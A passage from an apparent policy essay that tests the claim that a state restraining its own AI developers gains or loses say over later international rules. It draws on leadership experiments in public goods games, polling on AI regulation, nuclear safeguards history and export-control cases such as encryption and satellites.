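Public goods games give a somewhat better picture of leadership. In the data that Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled, players gave 38 per cent of their tokens without a leader and 51 per cent with one. In the eleven studies that tested both arrangements, with 369 groups in total, the gap was about 11 percentage points after they allowed for differences between the studies. Giving declined over time in both kinds of group. It declined more slowly with a leader, though that finding depends on a single study.

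Another meta-analysis, Eichenseer's *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (2023), found that followers give about 79 per cent of what the leader gives. Leaders gain less than their followers but are usually no worse off than the average player in a group without one. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data, leaders give 60 per cent of their tokens and followers give 48 per cent. Under Gächter and Renner's payoff rule, with four players holding 20 tokens each, the leader would end with 24.3 and each follower with 26.7, compared with 24.6 for everyone in a group without a leader. The leader roughly breaks even because each follower raises their giving by nearly half as much as the leader does. In the 2003 pollution game, followers responded less than a sixth as much.

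Eichenseer also found that leadership works better when players can punish and reward one another. This is encouraging for proposals that combine leading by example with a penalty, such as denying advanced chips to states that do not regulate their own developers. But it means leading by example has a weaker effect on its own.

Sometimes the leader's example has no measurable effect. Gächter and Renner compared 12 groups that had a leader with 12 that did not. Players gave an average of 9.6 tokens with a leader and 10.2 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Players were also asked how much they expected others to give, and their answers help explain why the example had no measurable effect. In the first round, followers' expectations closely tracked the leader's contribution. After that, an extra token from the leader raised followers' expectations of one another by 0.37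 tokens, while an extra token from the other followers in the previous round raised them by 0.52. Once followers had let each other down, the leader could not easily restore their confidence, and leaders gradually gave less too.

Yu and Kocher (2020) point to several other studies with weak or insignificant effects, and in three of Eisenkopf and Kölpin's eleven comparisons, groups with a leader gave slightly less on average than groups without one. Leaders made the most difference where people would otherwise have given little. In the four studies where players without a leader gave less than 35 per cent, a leader raised giving by 17 to 31 percentage points. Where players without a leader already gave more than half, adding one brought no clear gain. Chance probably accounts for some of this pattern, because if a group without a leader happens to give little, any leader will look effective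 by comparison.

If governments behave like Gächter and Renner's followers, a state that restricts its AI developers has the most influence at the start, before other governments have seen how everyone else reacts. An American limit might impress India or Japan in the first month, but a year later they would probably care more about whether China and Europe had followed.

### What the games leave out

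Players in these games get a fresh 20 tokens every round, so a leader who holds back in round one starts round two with as many tokens as everyone else, and no player can gain a permanent lead. A country that stops training AI models for a year may start the next year behind, and its rival may use the better models to extend its lead. Players also have roughly equal power, and the worst they can threaten each other with is acting selfishly.

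The players also differ from governments. They are anonymous and cannot talk to each other, and van der Heijden and Moxnes note that the players have no lobby groups and no institutions for negotiating quotas. Ten of the 14 studies that Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled took place in Germany. Researchers usually pick the leader at random, which helps isolate the effect of the example, but a state that restricts itself has chosen to do so and may have an obvious motive.

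Most importantly for the forfeiture and authority claims, players do not write any rules, so the experiments measure whether others imitate a leader, not whether the leader has more say in a later agreement. In a 2000 report, van der Heijden and Moxnes thought it "not unlikely" that acting alone would also speed up negotiations and lead to better treaties, but left that question to further research.

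A leader can get others to follow its example and still end up with less bargaining power than they have. Suppose the five players of the 2003 pollution game could negotiate after their last round, and that they would go on playing as before if the talks failed. Full cooperation would earn the group 40 points a round. If the players could divide these freely, the Nash rule would give each of them their payoff without a deal plus a fifth of what the deal adds. Players who had never had a leader would get 8 each. After ten rounds of leadership, the leader would get about 5.1 and each follower about 8.7, even though the followers had cut their pollution because of the leader's example. The result would be different if the leader could threaten to stop cooperating, or cared more about total pollution than about points.

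A better test of whether restraint reduces a player's say in later rules would let players restrain themselves first and then bargain over a limit that binds everyone, with any lead carrying over from round to round. Simulation games in which teams play governments in an AI race can include all these features. But their outcomes are likely to depend heavily on what the designers assume about the technology, and we cannot infer from a few teams of volunteers how often real governments would make the same choices.

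### Whether voters would accept going first

A government that restrains its own developers also has to keep its voters' support until the negotiations. A rival that expects the next election to end the restraint has less reason to respond. Politicians often assume that voters will not make sacrifices unless other countries do too.

Research on climate policy gives only partial support to this assumption. McGrath and Bernauer (2017) reviewed the evidence in *How strong is public support for unilateral climate policy* and called people "surprisingly nonreciprocal" because their views depended mainly on personal attitudes and on costs, not on what other countries did. In a survey experiment in China, Bernauer and Dong found strong support for climate policies that did not depend on action by others.

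For *Domestic provision of global public goods* (2022), Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer ran survey experiments in China and the United States. Support for climate action at home rose when people learned that other countries were cutting emissions, but did not always fall when they learned that others were emitting more. Of these findings, this one best supports the authority claim, because it suggests that restraint in one country can make restraint more popular in another. It may not carry over to AI, because Americans do not generally fear that China will use its extra emissions to dominate them, and because Chinese leaders can ignore public opinion more easily than American ones.

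In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary AI regulations, with features varied at random, and asked which they preferred. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a rule that put safety before innovation than one that did the reverse. People in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. This suggests that the two publics whose governments matter most are the least enthusiastic about an international agreement, though Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask whether a country should act alone.

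American polls come closer to the question of acting alone, but the answers depend on the wording. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Support for caution was weaker in a Politico poll that spelled out the possible downside. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind.

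Many Americans want both AI safety and American leadership in AI. In a March 2025 survey described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, majorities supported stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive, and also supported keeping America's lead. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that, by October 2026, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and slightly under half considered competing with China highly important.

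A campaign group called America's New Majority Project tested how stable these views were by asking people about AI policy, raising the prospect of China becoming the world leader, and then asking again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 per cent, while 50 per cent still wanted limits. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the mention of China rather than from being asked twice. Still, an American government that restrained its laboratories could probably expect public support at first, and its opponents would know to warn about China taking the lead.

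## Nuclear safeguards: what states without weapons won and what suppliers lost

Unlike the volunteers in the laboratory experiments, governments write rules, and they have been writing nuclear ones since the 1950s. Several gave up weapons, materials or sales before the rules were final.

### What the treaty promises and what inspectors check

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in March 1970. It allows the five countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 to keep their weapons, while every other member promises not to acquire any. In exchange, members without weapons keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and all members agree to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A committee of eighteen nations debated the treaty, but according to the Acronym Institute, the final text came largely from talks between the United States and the Soviet Union.

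Members without weapons must also accept safeguards, which are accounting and inspections meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material from civilian use to bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries these out. A plant's operator records all the nuclear material that enters and leaves, and regularly takes stock of what is there. IAEA inspectors check the records and take some measurements themselves. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 48, it should have 102. If it has only 101.8, someone may have stolen the missing 0.2 kilograms, or the measurements may be imprecise.

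Seals and cameras help to rule out theft, but some uncertainty always remains. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* describes a 1967 trial at a plant in New York State in which less than 0.3 per cent of the material went unaccounted for. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, 0.3 per cent would be 24 kilograms, enough for several bombs.

### How industrial states limited the inspections

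The NPT left the details of inspection to an agreement that each member without nuclear weapons must sign with the IAEA. A month after the treaty took effect, the IAEA's governing board set up a committee to draft a standard version. About 50 states took part in its 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971 (Vestergaard, 2016, *The History of the Starting Point*). The resulting text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is still the model for these agreements.

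Fischer reports that the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe wanted inspectors to have extensive access. West Germany, Japan and other industrial states without weapons wanted limits. *Safeguards* is a set of articles by five participants. One of them, Ungerer (1971), who was West Germany's representative in Vienna, explains that the states that wanted limits feared for their nuclear industries, since inspectors would enter their plants while the nuclear-armed states had no such obligation. Another, Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, wrote that safeguards should not be "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder".

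The table sets out their main concerns and what the committee agreed, with paragraph numbers from INFCIRC/153.

| Concern | What the industrial states won | What the IAEA kept |
|---|---|---|
| Access to plants | Routine inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" and see the records (76) | Wider access for initial checks, and for special inspections if the state agrees or the board finds them urgent (18, 76, 77) |
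| National control systems | The IAEA verifies the findings of the state's own accounting system (7, 31) | Its inspectors also make independent measurements (7) |
| Burden of inspections | Yearly ceilings on routine inspection (79, 80) | Some visits without notice (84) |
| Trade secrets | States provide the minimum information, and sensitive designs can stay on their premises (5, 8) | Inspectors may examine those designs there (8) |
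| Choice of inspectors | A state can reject individual inspectors (9, 85) | The board can act if repeated refusals impede inspections (9) |

Inspectors may spend at most 30 × √E person-days a year on routine visits to a plant that handles plutonium, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. A plant with 900 kilograms can therefore receive up to 900 person-days of inspection a year, and one with 3,600 kilograms up to 1,800. The limit for any plutonium plant above a minimum size is at least 450 person-days, while an ordinary reactor adds only 50 to the total allowed for the country.

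Some demands failed. Japan first proposed that the IAEA should check only whether a state was operating its control system, without verifying the results. The United States, the Soviet Union and others insisted on independent measurements, and Japan gave way.

### Renunciation, or the power to refuse?

West Germany and Japan had both renounced nuclear weapons before the committee met. West Germany promised its allies in 1954 not to make any on its territory, and in 1967 Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, ruled out possessing, making or hosting them. In Vienna, both relied on having signed the NPT but not yet ratified it. The authority claim would instead lead us to expect that their earlier restraint earned them their influence.

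According to Fischer, Japan and the five non-nuclear members of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear authority, made clear that they would not ratify until they knew exactly what inspections they would have to accept. Ungerer writes that if the committee had failed, several countries might never have ratified, and relations between the superpowers and the industrial states would have suffered.

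Finland took the opposite approach. It was so eager to conclude an agreement that the IAEA's staff used exploratory talks with a Finnish delegation to prepare a first draft, based on the existing inspection system. After 31 governments sent in comments, the staff found they had to introduce several new concepts. The most important was inspection at strategic points, which the industrial states wanted. By going first, Finland influenced the initial draft but had little control over how it changed.

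Early ratifiers also had the advantage of numbers. By March 1971, 63 states without weapons had ratified the treaty (IAEA 1971). Many had hardly any nuclear industry and, according to Ungerer, would have been content to reuse the existing system. However, the treaty required them to start negotiating their own agreements within 180 days and finish within 18 months. States that had not ratified had no deadline, and the superpowers needed them more.

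The NPT's backers needed Japan and West Germany to join because both could build nuclear weapons. A 1974 American intelligence estimate, described in the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018), found that Japan was keeping the option of a weapon open and could produce one within a few years. The CIA thought Japan was highly unlikely to do so unless American protection collapsed. Still, an NPT without Japan and West Germany would have left out two of the countries that most needed to be in it, whereas few people would have worried if a country with no reactors had refused to ratify.

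The industrial states also had expertise. Fischer attributes many of the ideas in INFCIRC/153 to a West German research centre in Karlsruhe, which had worked out how to track material through a whole nuclear industry with few inspectors. The United States also wanted some of the same things. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission wrote in his contribution to *Safeguards* that his government had always supported a role for national accounting systems. So we can't credit every favourable clause to pressure from the states that had not ratified.

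Their refusal had a clearer effect after the committee finished. Euratom already had its own inspectors, and its members proposed that these inspectors apply the safeguards while the IAEA made only spot checks. The IAEA rejected this. Under the compromise of April 1973, both organisations inspect, but Euratom's inspectors spend more days at each plant. Japan demanded similar treatment and got it on condition that it create an equally effective and independent national system. The IAEA's negotiators said they had made these special arrangements for technical reasons. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction", because the arrangements were needed to get Japan and the Euratom states to ratify. The Euratom states ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

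The power to refuse was limited and required concessions. In *West Germany's Diplomatic Actions to Bring forward the Conclusion of the IAEA-EURATOM Agreement*, Tsuzaki (2014) finds that West Germany set out to minimise the IAEA's influence over Euratom and succeeded. But it needed French consent even to open the talks, and got it only after agreeing to exempt France from Euratom inspection. West Germany also could not have held out forever, because both superpowers were pressing it to ratify and its government wanted better relations with Eastern Europe.

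Renouncing nuclear weapons may have helped these states by making their demands look commercial rather than like cover for a bomb, and it did not stop them from bargaining hard. They had never built the weapons they renounced, and they kept the reactors and scientists they would have needed to reverse that decision. They were present for the whole negotiation, and the final text contained much of what they wanted. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted it as the standard for others, although the NPT did not require either of them to admit inspectors.

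States without nuclear weapons also used their say to push for weaker inspections. Iraq joined the NPT and let inspectors visit the sites it had declared, while running a secret weapons programme that they discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, partly because their routine access was limited. Governments that propose an AI agency modelled on the IAEA could face similar demands for weaker inspections from countries with AI companies. Most middle powers would be in Finland's position, with little to withhold.

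### America sets an example on plutonium

In the 1970s the United States restricted its own nuclear industry, which is a closer parallel to a government restraining its AI developers. The restriction covered reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium can fuel reactors, but it can also be used in bombs, as India showed with a test explosion in 1974.

In October 1976, President Gerald Ford announced that American companies would not go ahead with reprocessing unless the world could control the risks (White House, *Nuclear Policy Statement*, 1976). He also asked all nations to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years. His successor, Jimmy Carter, went further in *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (1977). Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely, refused federal money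 for completing a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, and postponed commercial breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume.

Carter hoped that other nations would follow this example, according to a critic whose account PBS reproduces. In an early 1977 policy review, published by the National Security Archive, the State Department similarly expected the domestic programme, "more than any other element", to signal American intentions to other countries.

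Carter's decision to give up reprocessing was a fairly weak signal by Brandt and Nannerup's test, because a government with no fear of proliferation might have made the same choice to save money. Carter himself said that nuclear power could be economic without reprocessing and that America had plenty of coal. The United States also kept the plutonium in its weapons. Giving up reprocessing looked like a much greater sacrifice for countries with little fuel of their own. Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, called his country's nuclear energy goals a matter of "life and death".

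Few countries followed the American example at home. Britain and France later expanded their reprocessing plants. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their plans, but they did so before Ford's speech, under direct American pressure. Pakistan continued despite losing American aid. American requests to limit exports had more success. France announced in December 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and West Germany did the same in June 1977, though it kept an earlier contract to supply Brazil. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, reviews American efforts in Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan and concludes that optimism about Washington's ability to dissuade other countries is misplaced.

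Japan had just completed a reprocessing plant at Tokai Mura and needed American permission to reprocess fuel from the United States, so Carter could have blocked much of the plant's work. In 1977 he accepted a compromise that let it operate, recognising that Washington could not impose its will on a close ally. The two sides bargained over permission for particular fuel, and America's restraint at home seems to have contributed little to the outcome.

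### What the fuel cycle evaluation concluded

Carter also wanted other governments to re-examine the case for plutonium. At his initiative, an international conference in Washington launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation in October 1977. Skjoldebrand, in *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*, reports that 66 countries took part and that the working groups held 134 meetings. The participants agreed from the start that it was a technical study, not a negotiation, and that its results would not be binding.

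An American, Abram Chayes, chaired the coordinating committee, but the countries that volunteered to run the eight working groups had more influence over the details. Japan and Britain, which both wanted to reprocess, led the group on reprocessing. Belgium, Italy and the Soviet Union led the group on breeder reactors. The United States co-led only the group on advanced reactors and fuel cycles.

The evaluation ended in February 1980 without the alternatives to plutonium that Carter had hoped for. According to the National Security Archive, it did not rank fuel cycles by how much they helped a country towards a bomb, and it found no technical way to remove the risks of reprocessing. An internal American assessment, the *INFCE Status Report* (1979), had anticipated a mixed outcome:

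- Washington gained an admission that using plutonium in ordinary reactors had only marginal economic benefits. It also won agreement that reprocessing did not make waste disposal easier, and that research reactors should use less enriched uranium.
- It lost on breeder reactors, for which the study made a strong economic case. The study also exaggerated future growth in nuclear power, played down the dangers of plutonium and came close to treating all fuel cycles as equally risky.

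People then used the study to argue against the United States, which had proposed it. *Summary of INFCE Overview Report*, Hanrahan's memo to a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, contains a draft reply to people who were claiming that the United States agreed with the passages in favour of reprocessing. If the United States restrained its own AI companies and then convened a similar study of AI risks, the countries most opposed to restraint might volunteer to write the chapters on it.

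Congress did not wait for the results before passing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which called for new terms in existing cooperation agreements and prohibited other countries from reprocessing American fuel without consent. Imai complained that the United States could no longer impose "its version of truth" but could cause enormous disturbances by trying. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified*, Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the law's short-term effect on international controls had been limited. In testimony published as *Implementation and Impact of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978* (1981), GAO noted that more countries had joined the NPT and that demand for reprocessing had been lower than expected, but also that other suppliers had made sensitive sales over American objections.

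President Ronald Reagan lifted the ban on commercial reprocessing in October 1981, but American companies did not take it up because it was too expensive. That same month, his administration relaxed its control over Tokai Mura, according to the National Security Archive's *US-Japan Negotiations Over Reprocessing, Plutonium Use* (2019). A 1987 agreement gave Japan advance consent to reprocess American fuel. South Korea, which had given up its plans in the 1970s, still could not reprocess thirty years later, and its government asked why Japan could. Both were American allies, but Japan had refused to give way and got better terms. Japan also had a longer record of peaceful nuclear work and faced fewer suspicions, so persistence may not be the whole explanation.

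Carter's economic argument has held up much better than his diplomacy. In 1980 a Japanese research institute concluded that Japan did not need a second reprocessing plant, a finding that a White House commentary called "something of a bombshell". By 2017 Japan owned 48 tonnes of separated plutonium and had no clear use for most of it. High costs probably did more than the American example to deter other countries from reprocessing.

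### Did a smaller market share mean less say?

Supporters of the American nuclear industry argue that a country must sell reactors to influence safeguards. GAO advised Congress in the 1970s that "continued dominance in nuclear sales" would give the United States the best opportunity to promote its policies. More recently, *The US Shouldn't Abandon the Nuclear Energy Market*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Ashley Finan of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance telling a Senate committee that if the United States is not a major supplier, "we cede that influence".

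American companies' share of reactor exports outside the communist countries fell from 86 per cent in 1970–73 to less than half in 1974–79, according to GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980). The timing makes it hard to blame the reprocessing policy. Ford already described the loss of market share in the speech that announced the deferral, and the act came two years later. GAO points to foreign manufacturers, some of which had bought American technology, that took over their home markets and then competed abroad. Its auditors could not determine whether the act had caused American companies to lose any sales.

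The United States lost control of the reactor fuel supply in the same years. It had once been the only seller of enriched uranium for reactors outside the communist countries, but by 1980 other countries had built enrichment plants. GAO's *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy* (1980) called it outdated to rely on American enrichment as a tool against proliferation.

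However, international rules became stricter as the American market share fell. The United States brought the main suppliers together in London in 1975, and in 1978 they published common guidelines for nuclear exports. In 1992 the suppliers agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, which Washington had long wanted. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. American companies were selling few reactors abroad by then. These successes show that a state could lose most of its market share and still get stricter rules, but market share may still have mattered, since the United States remained a superpower with many allies.

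The industry's argument is more convincing for bilateral deals. Japan needed American permission to reprocess because it had bought American fuel on that condition. Western European governments could continue reprocessing without permission, and in 1978 they declined to negotiate. A sale gives the seller a say over a particular buyer for as long as the fuel lasts, but much less control over rules for everyone.

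America's deferral therefore provides little support for either the forfeiture claim or the authority claim. The United States gave up a business that it could legally resume, and it lifted the deferral after less than five years. It kept its weapons, its alliances and its rights over fuel it had already sold. It convened the evaluation and attended throughout, but the final reports did not adopt its main preference, and the countries most committed to reprocessing did not copy its restraint. But nothing suggests that it would have got a better text by reprocessing as well, which would have given its opponents another example to cite.

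### Sweden: diplomacy before renunciation

Sweden spent the 1950s and much of the 1960s making sure it could build nuclear weapons if it decided to. During those years it also became one of the most active countries in disarmament talks. In 1961 its foreign minister, Östen Undén, proposed a club of states without nuclear weapons, and the UN General Assembly adopted a Swedish-backed resolution asking governments on what terms they would join. The next year Sweden joined the eighteen-nation committee that later debated the NPT, where Alva Myrdal led its delegation. It gave up the option of building nuclear weapons in 1968, when it signed the treaty.

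Most of this diplomacy came before the renunciation and cannot have resulted from it. Sweden had a seat because it was neutral in the Cold War and both superpowers found it acceptable. Its advanced nuclear programme probably made them more interested in its views, since a non-proliferation treaty needed to include states that could otherwise build a bomb.

Myrdal wanted the NPT to come with a ban on nuclear tests and an end to the production of bomb material, but the superpowers agreed to neither. Sweden did get a mention of the test-ban goal in the preamble and the words "at an early date" in the article on ending the arms race. More than half a century later, the nuclear-armed states still have thousands of warheads.

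Sweden had a more tangible influence on test monitoring. A test ban is hard to enforce unless other countries can tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and Swedish seismologists were good at this. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international group of experts began designing a worldwide detection network, and its work became a basis for the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That treaty has not entered into force, because the United States, China and several other required states have not ratified it, but most of the network is running.

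For some years after 1968, Sweden could have revived its weapons work because it kept its reactors and engineers. Its influence came from its neutrality and expertise, which did not depend on having a weapons programme. It took part at every stage and got more of what it wanted on technical matters than on political ones. Britain's work on AI testing is more like Sweden's role than like a halt to development.

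### South Africa: a seat regained

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. It had six complete bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme to end in 1990. It joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the bombs' existence two years later.

Nuclear weapons did not give South Africa a say in international nuclear rules. In 1977, when other governments strongly suspected that it was developing them, the IAEA's board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt, and two years later the agency's general conference refused to seat the South African delegation. Apartheid was a large part of the reason, so the end of white rule in 1994 would probably have improved the country's standing even if it had never built a bomb. But it could not have taken part in NPT conferences as a member while it kept its weapons.

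The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members met in New York to decide whether to extend it permanently or for limited periods. The nuclear-armed members wanted a permanent treaty. Many developing countries preferred limited periods because regular renewals would let them keep asking for disarmament. In the terms of the bargaining models, they would give up their best threat by agreeing to a permanent extension.

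South Africa had looked favourably on limited extensions, and the United States lobbied hard to change its mind. At the conference, South Africa supported permanent extension but proposed combining it with a set of disarmament principles and a stronger process for reviewing progress. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, built a package around these ideas, which members adopted without a vote. The package called for a complete test ban by 1996 and for talks on ending production of material for bombs.

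It is unclear how much of this influence South Africa owed to having disarmed. Giving up its weapons made it hard to dismiss as either a friend of the nuclear-armed states or a country that had never faced the choice. But it also had Nelson Mandela as president and great influence among developing countries. More than half of the treaty's members had already co-sponsored a proposal for permanent extension, which was enough to pass it. South Africa helped to replace a divisive majority vote with a consensus and to shape what was agreed in exchange for the extension. It did not decide whether the extension would be permanent, and its position on that question matched what the United States already wanted.

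South Africa kept much of the highly enriched uranium from its bombs, under IAEA seal, so it did not completely give up its latent capability. It attended the 1995 NPT conference, and the text adopted there included its principles. All five nuclear-armed members of the NPT joined the consensus, but they have carried out only part of the package. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, while formal talks on bomb material have never really begun.

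Other states gave up more than Sweden and South Africa but gained less, so disarmament has been a much worse route to influence than those two cases alone suggest. Ukraine transferred the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia by 1996, in return for assurances that did not protect it from invasion. Libya abandoned its weapons programme in 2003 and gained no noticeable role in writing nuclear rules.

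### A treaty without the nuclear-armed states

By the 2010s many governments had lost patience with the promise to negotiate on disarmament. Austria, Mexico, South Africa and others persuaded the UN General Assembly to hold talks in 2017 on banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, and the Netherlands was the only NATO member that did, after its parliament pressed the government to go. The conference could decide by vote, so no single country could block it.

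In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans members from developing, possessing, hosting, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and it requires help for people harmed by their use or testing. It took effect in January 2021 and now has more than 70 members. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend to ever join.

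States without weapons had far more control over this text than over the NPT, in which Sweden had won a few words. Most of them gave up nothing new, since the NPT already prohibited them from having nuclear weapons. They had the votes and a conference that could decide by vote, but their influence came mainly from the absence of any state strong enough to refuse. The text reflected their preferences, but the nuclear-armed states did not join.

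Two participants, Sweden and Switzerland, argued for stronger inspections, including the Additional Protocol. The treaty requires only that members keep the safeguards they already had, or accept INFCIRC/153 if they had none. The limits that West Germany and Japan secured by delaying ratification thus became part of the minimum standard in a treaty that other countries wrote nearly fifty years later. Sweden voted for the treaty but announced in 2019 that it would not sign, partly because of doubts about verification.

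## Export controls: what happens when a supplier restricts alone

Export controls cost a country sales but don't restrict its own development, as Carter's plutonium policy did and a halt to AI training would, so they test only part of the forfeiture and authority claims. But they show whether other suppliers follow a state that restricts alone, and what happens to its influence over the trade if they don't.

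The effect of restricting exports alone depends heavily on foreign availability, which means whether buyers can get the restricted product from another country. Under the US Export Administration Act of 1979, the government was supposed to drop a control if foreign suppliers already sold a comparable product in sufficient quantity, unless the president decided that national security required keeping it.

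### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Suppliers can avoid undercutting one another by agreeing on a common list, as the nuclear suppliers did in 1978. The model for such agreements was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris in 1950. Its members, eventually 17, were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia. They drew up lists of arms, nuclear goods and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and each member enforced the lists through its own law. A company that wanted to sell a listed machine tool to the Soviet Union needed its government to request an exception, and any other member could veto the request.

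The allies had several reasons to accept this. They feared the Soviet Union too, and in the early years they needed American aid, which they could lose under a 1951 law if they sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. But they did not accept every American demand. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave up in November.

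CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later with 33 founding members, including Russia. It now has 42 members, but China is not one of them. Members still agree on control lists by consensus, but none can veto another's sale. If one member refuses to sell a highly sensitive item and another approves essentially the same sale within three years, the second must report the sale but need not cancel it. A state that restricts alone under Wassenaar can therefore lose the sale to a competitor. Because Russia can also block additions to the lists, the United States and its allies have increasingly coordinated new controls outside the arrangement since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

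### Encryption: an agreement that lasted two years

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could usually export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In 1995 a French researcher showed that this was too few by breaking a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days on his institute's computers.

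In 1996 the Clinton administration began to let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a spare key. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as many guesses to find as a 40-bit key. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. By then, foreigners could buy stronger products elsewhere. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of them used strong algorithms.

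American officials knew that their controls would fail without support from other suppliers. They had lobbied for key recovery at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but its 1997 guidelines did not endorse it. In December 1998, they persuaded all 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to control mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits, which had previously been exempt. The members again refused to favour key recovery.

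The agreement soon broke down. France announced in January 1999 that it would let its own citizens use strong encryption, and Germany endorsed its free use in June. In September the White House said it would relax its rules, and from January 2000 American companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries. Wassenaar dropped the 64-bit limit in December 2000. Foreign competition was only one reason the United States relaxed its rules. Software companies had allies in Congress, and a federal appeals court had ruled in May 1999 that the controls on publishing encryption code violated freedom of speech.

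The United States took part throughout and got a text close to what it wanted, but the text did not last. The country had far more lasting influence on encryption through an open competition. Its standards agency invited cryptographers from around the world to submit designs and attack each other's, and in 2000 it chose a Belgian design as the new American standard. Much of the world now uses the standard, and no government had to be pressed to adopt it.

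### Satellites: a market share lost, for disputed reasons

After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed in 1996, investigators accused American companies of giving China useful advice about rockets while analysing the failure. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites and their parts onto the munitions list, effective March 1999. The owner of a European satellite with one listed American part then needed American permission to launch it on a Chinese rocket.

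The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put the American share of world satellite exports at 73 per cent in 1995 and 25 per cent in 2005. The American share of manufacturing revenue fell less, from over 60 per cent in the late 1990s to a little over 40 per cent by the mid-2000s. The Franco-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning free of parts covered by the American arms regulations, and China launched several of them. The label turned out to be wrong because an American supplier had sold controlled components without the required licences. Thales abandoned the line in 2013.

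In a government survey published in 2007, companies estimated that the new rules had lost them about $588 million a year in sales between 2003 and 2006. But they had an interest in a high figure, and the comparison between 1995 and 2005 starts four years before the law took effect. Demand for communications satellites also collapsed when the telecom boom ended, and European manufacturers had merged into stronger competitors with government support. The controls probably added to the lost sales, but nobody has convincingly separated their effect from these other causes.

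The controls did not become an international rule, and other suppliers went on treating commercial satellites as dual-use goods. In 2013 Congress let the president move most commercial satellites back to the less restrictive list. The change took effect in November 2014, though the ban on exports to China remained. The policy did keep most Western satellites off Chinese rockets, because replacing every American part was harder than advertised. The United States therefore kept some control over its allies' dealings with China, but it did not persuade them that this control was right.

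### Armed drones: a rule the United States could not amend

The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 as an agreement among seven governments to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It also covers drones. Its members, now 35, refuse by default to export any system that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Reaper, the main American armed drone, exceeds both limits, and until 2015 the United States had sold armed Reapers only to Britain.

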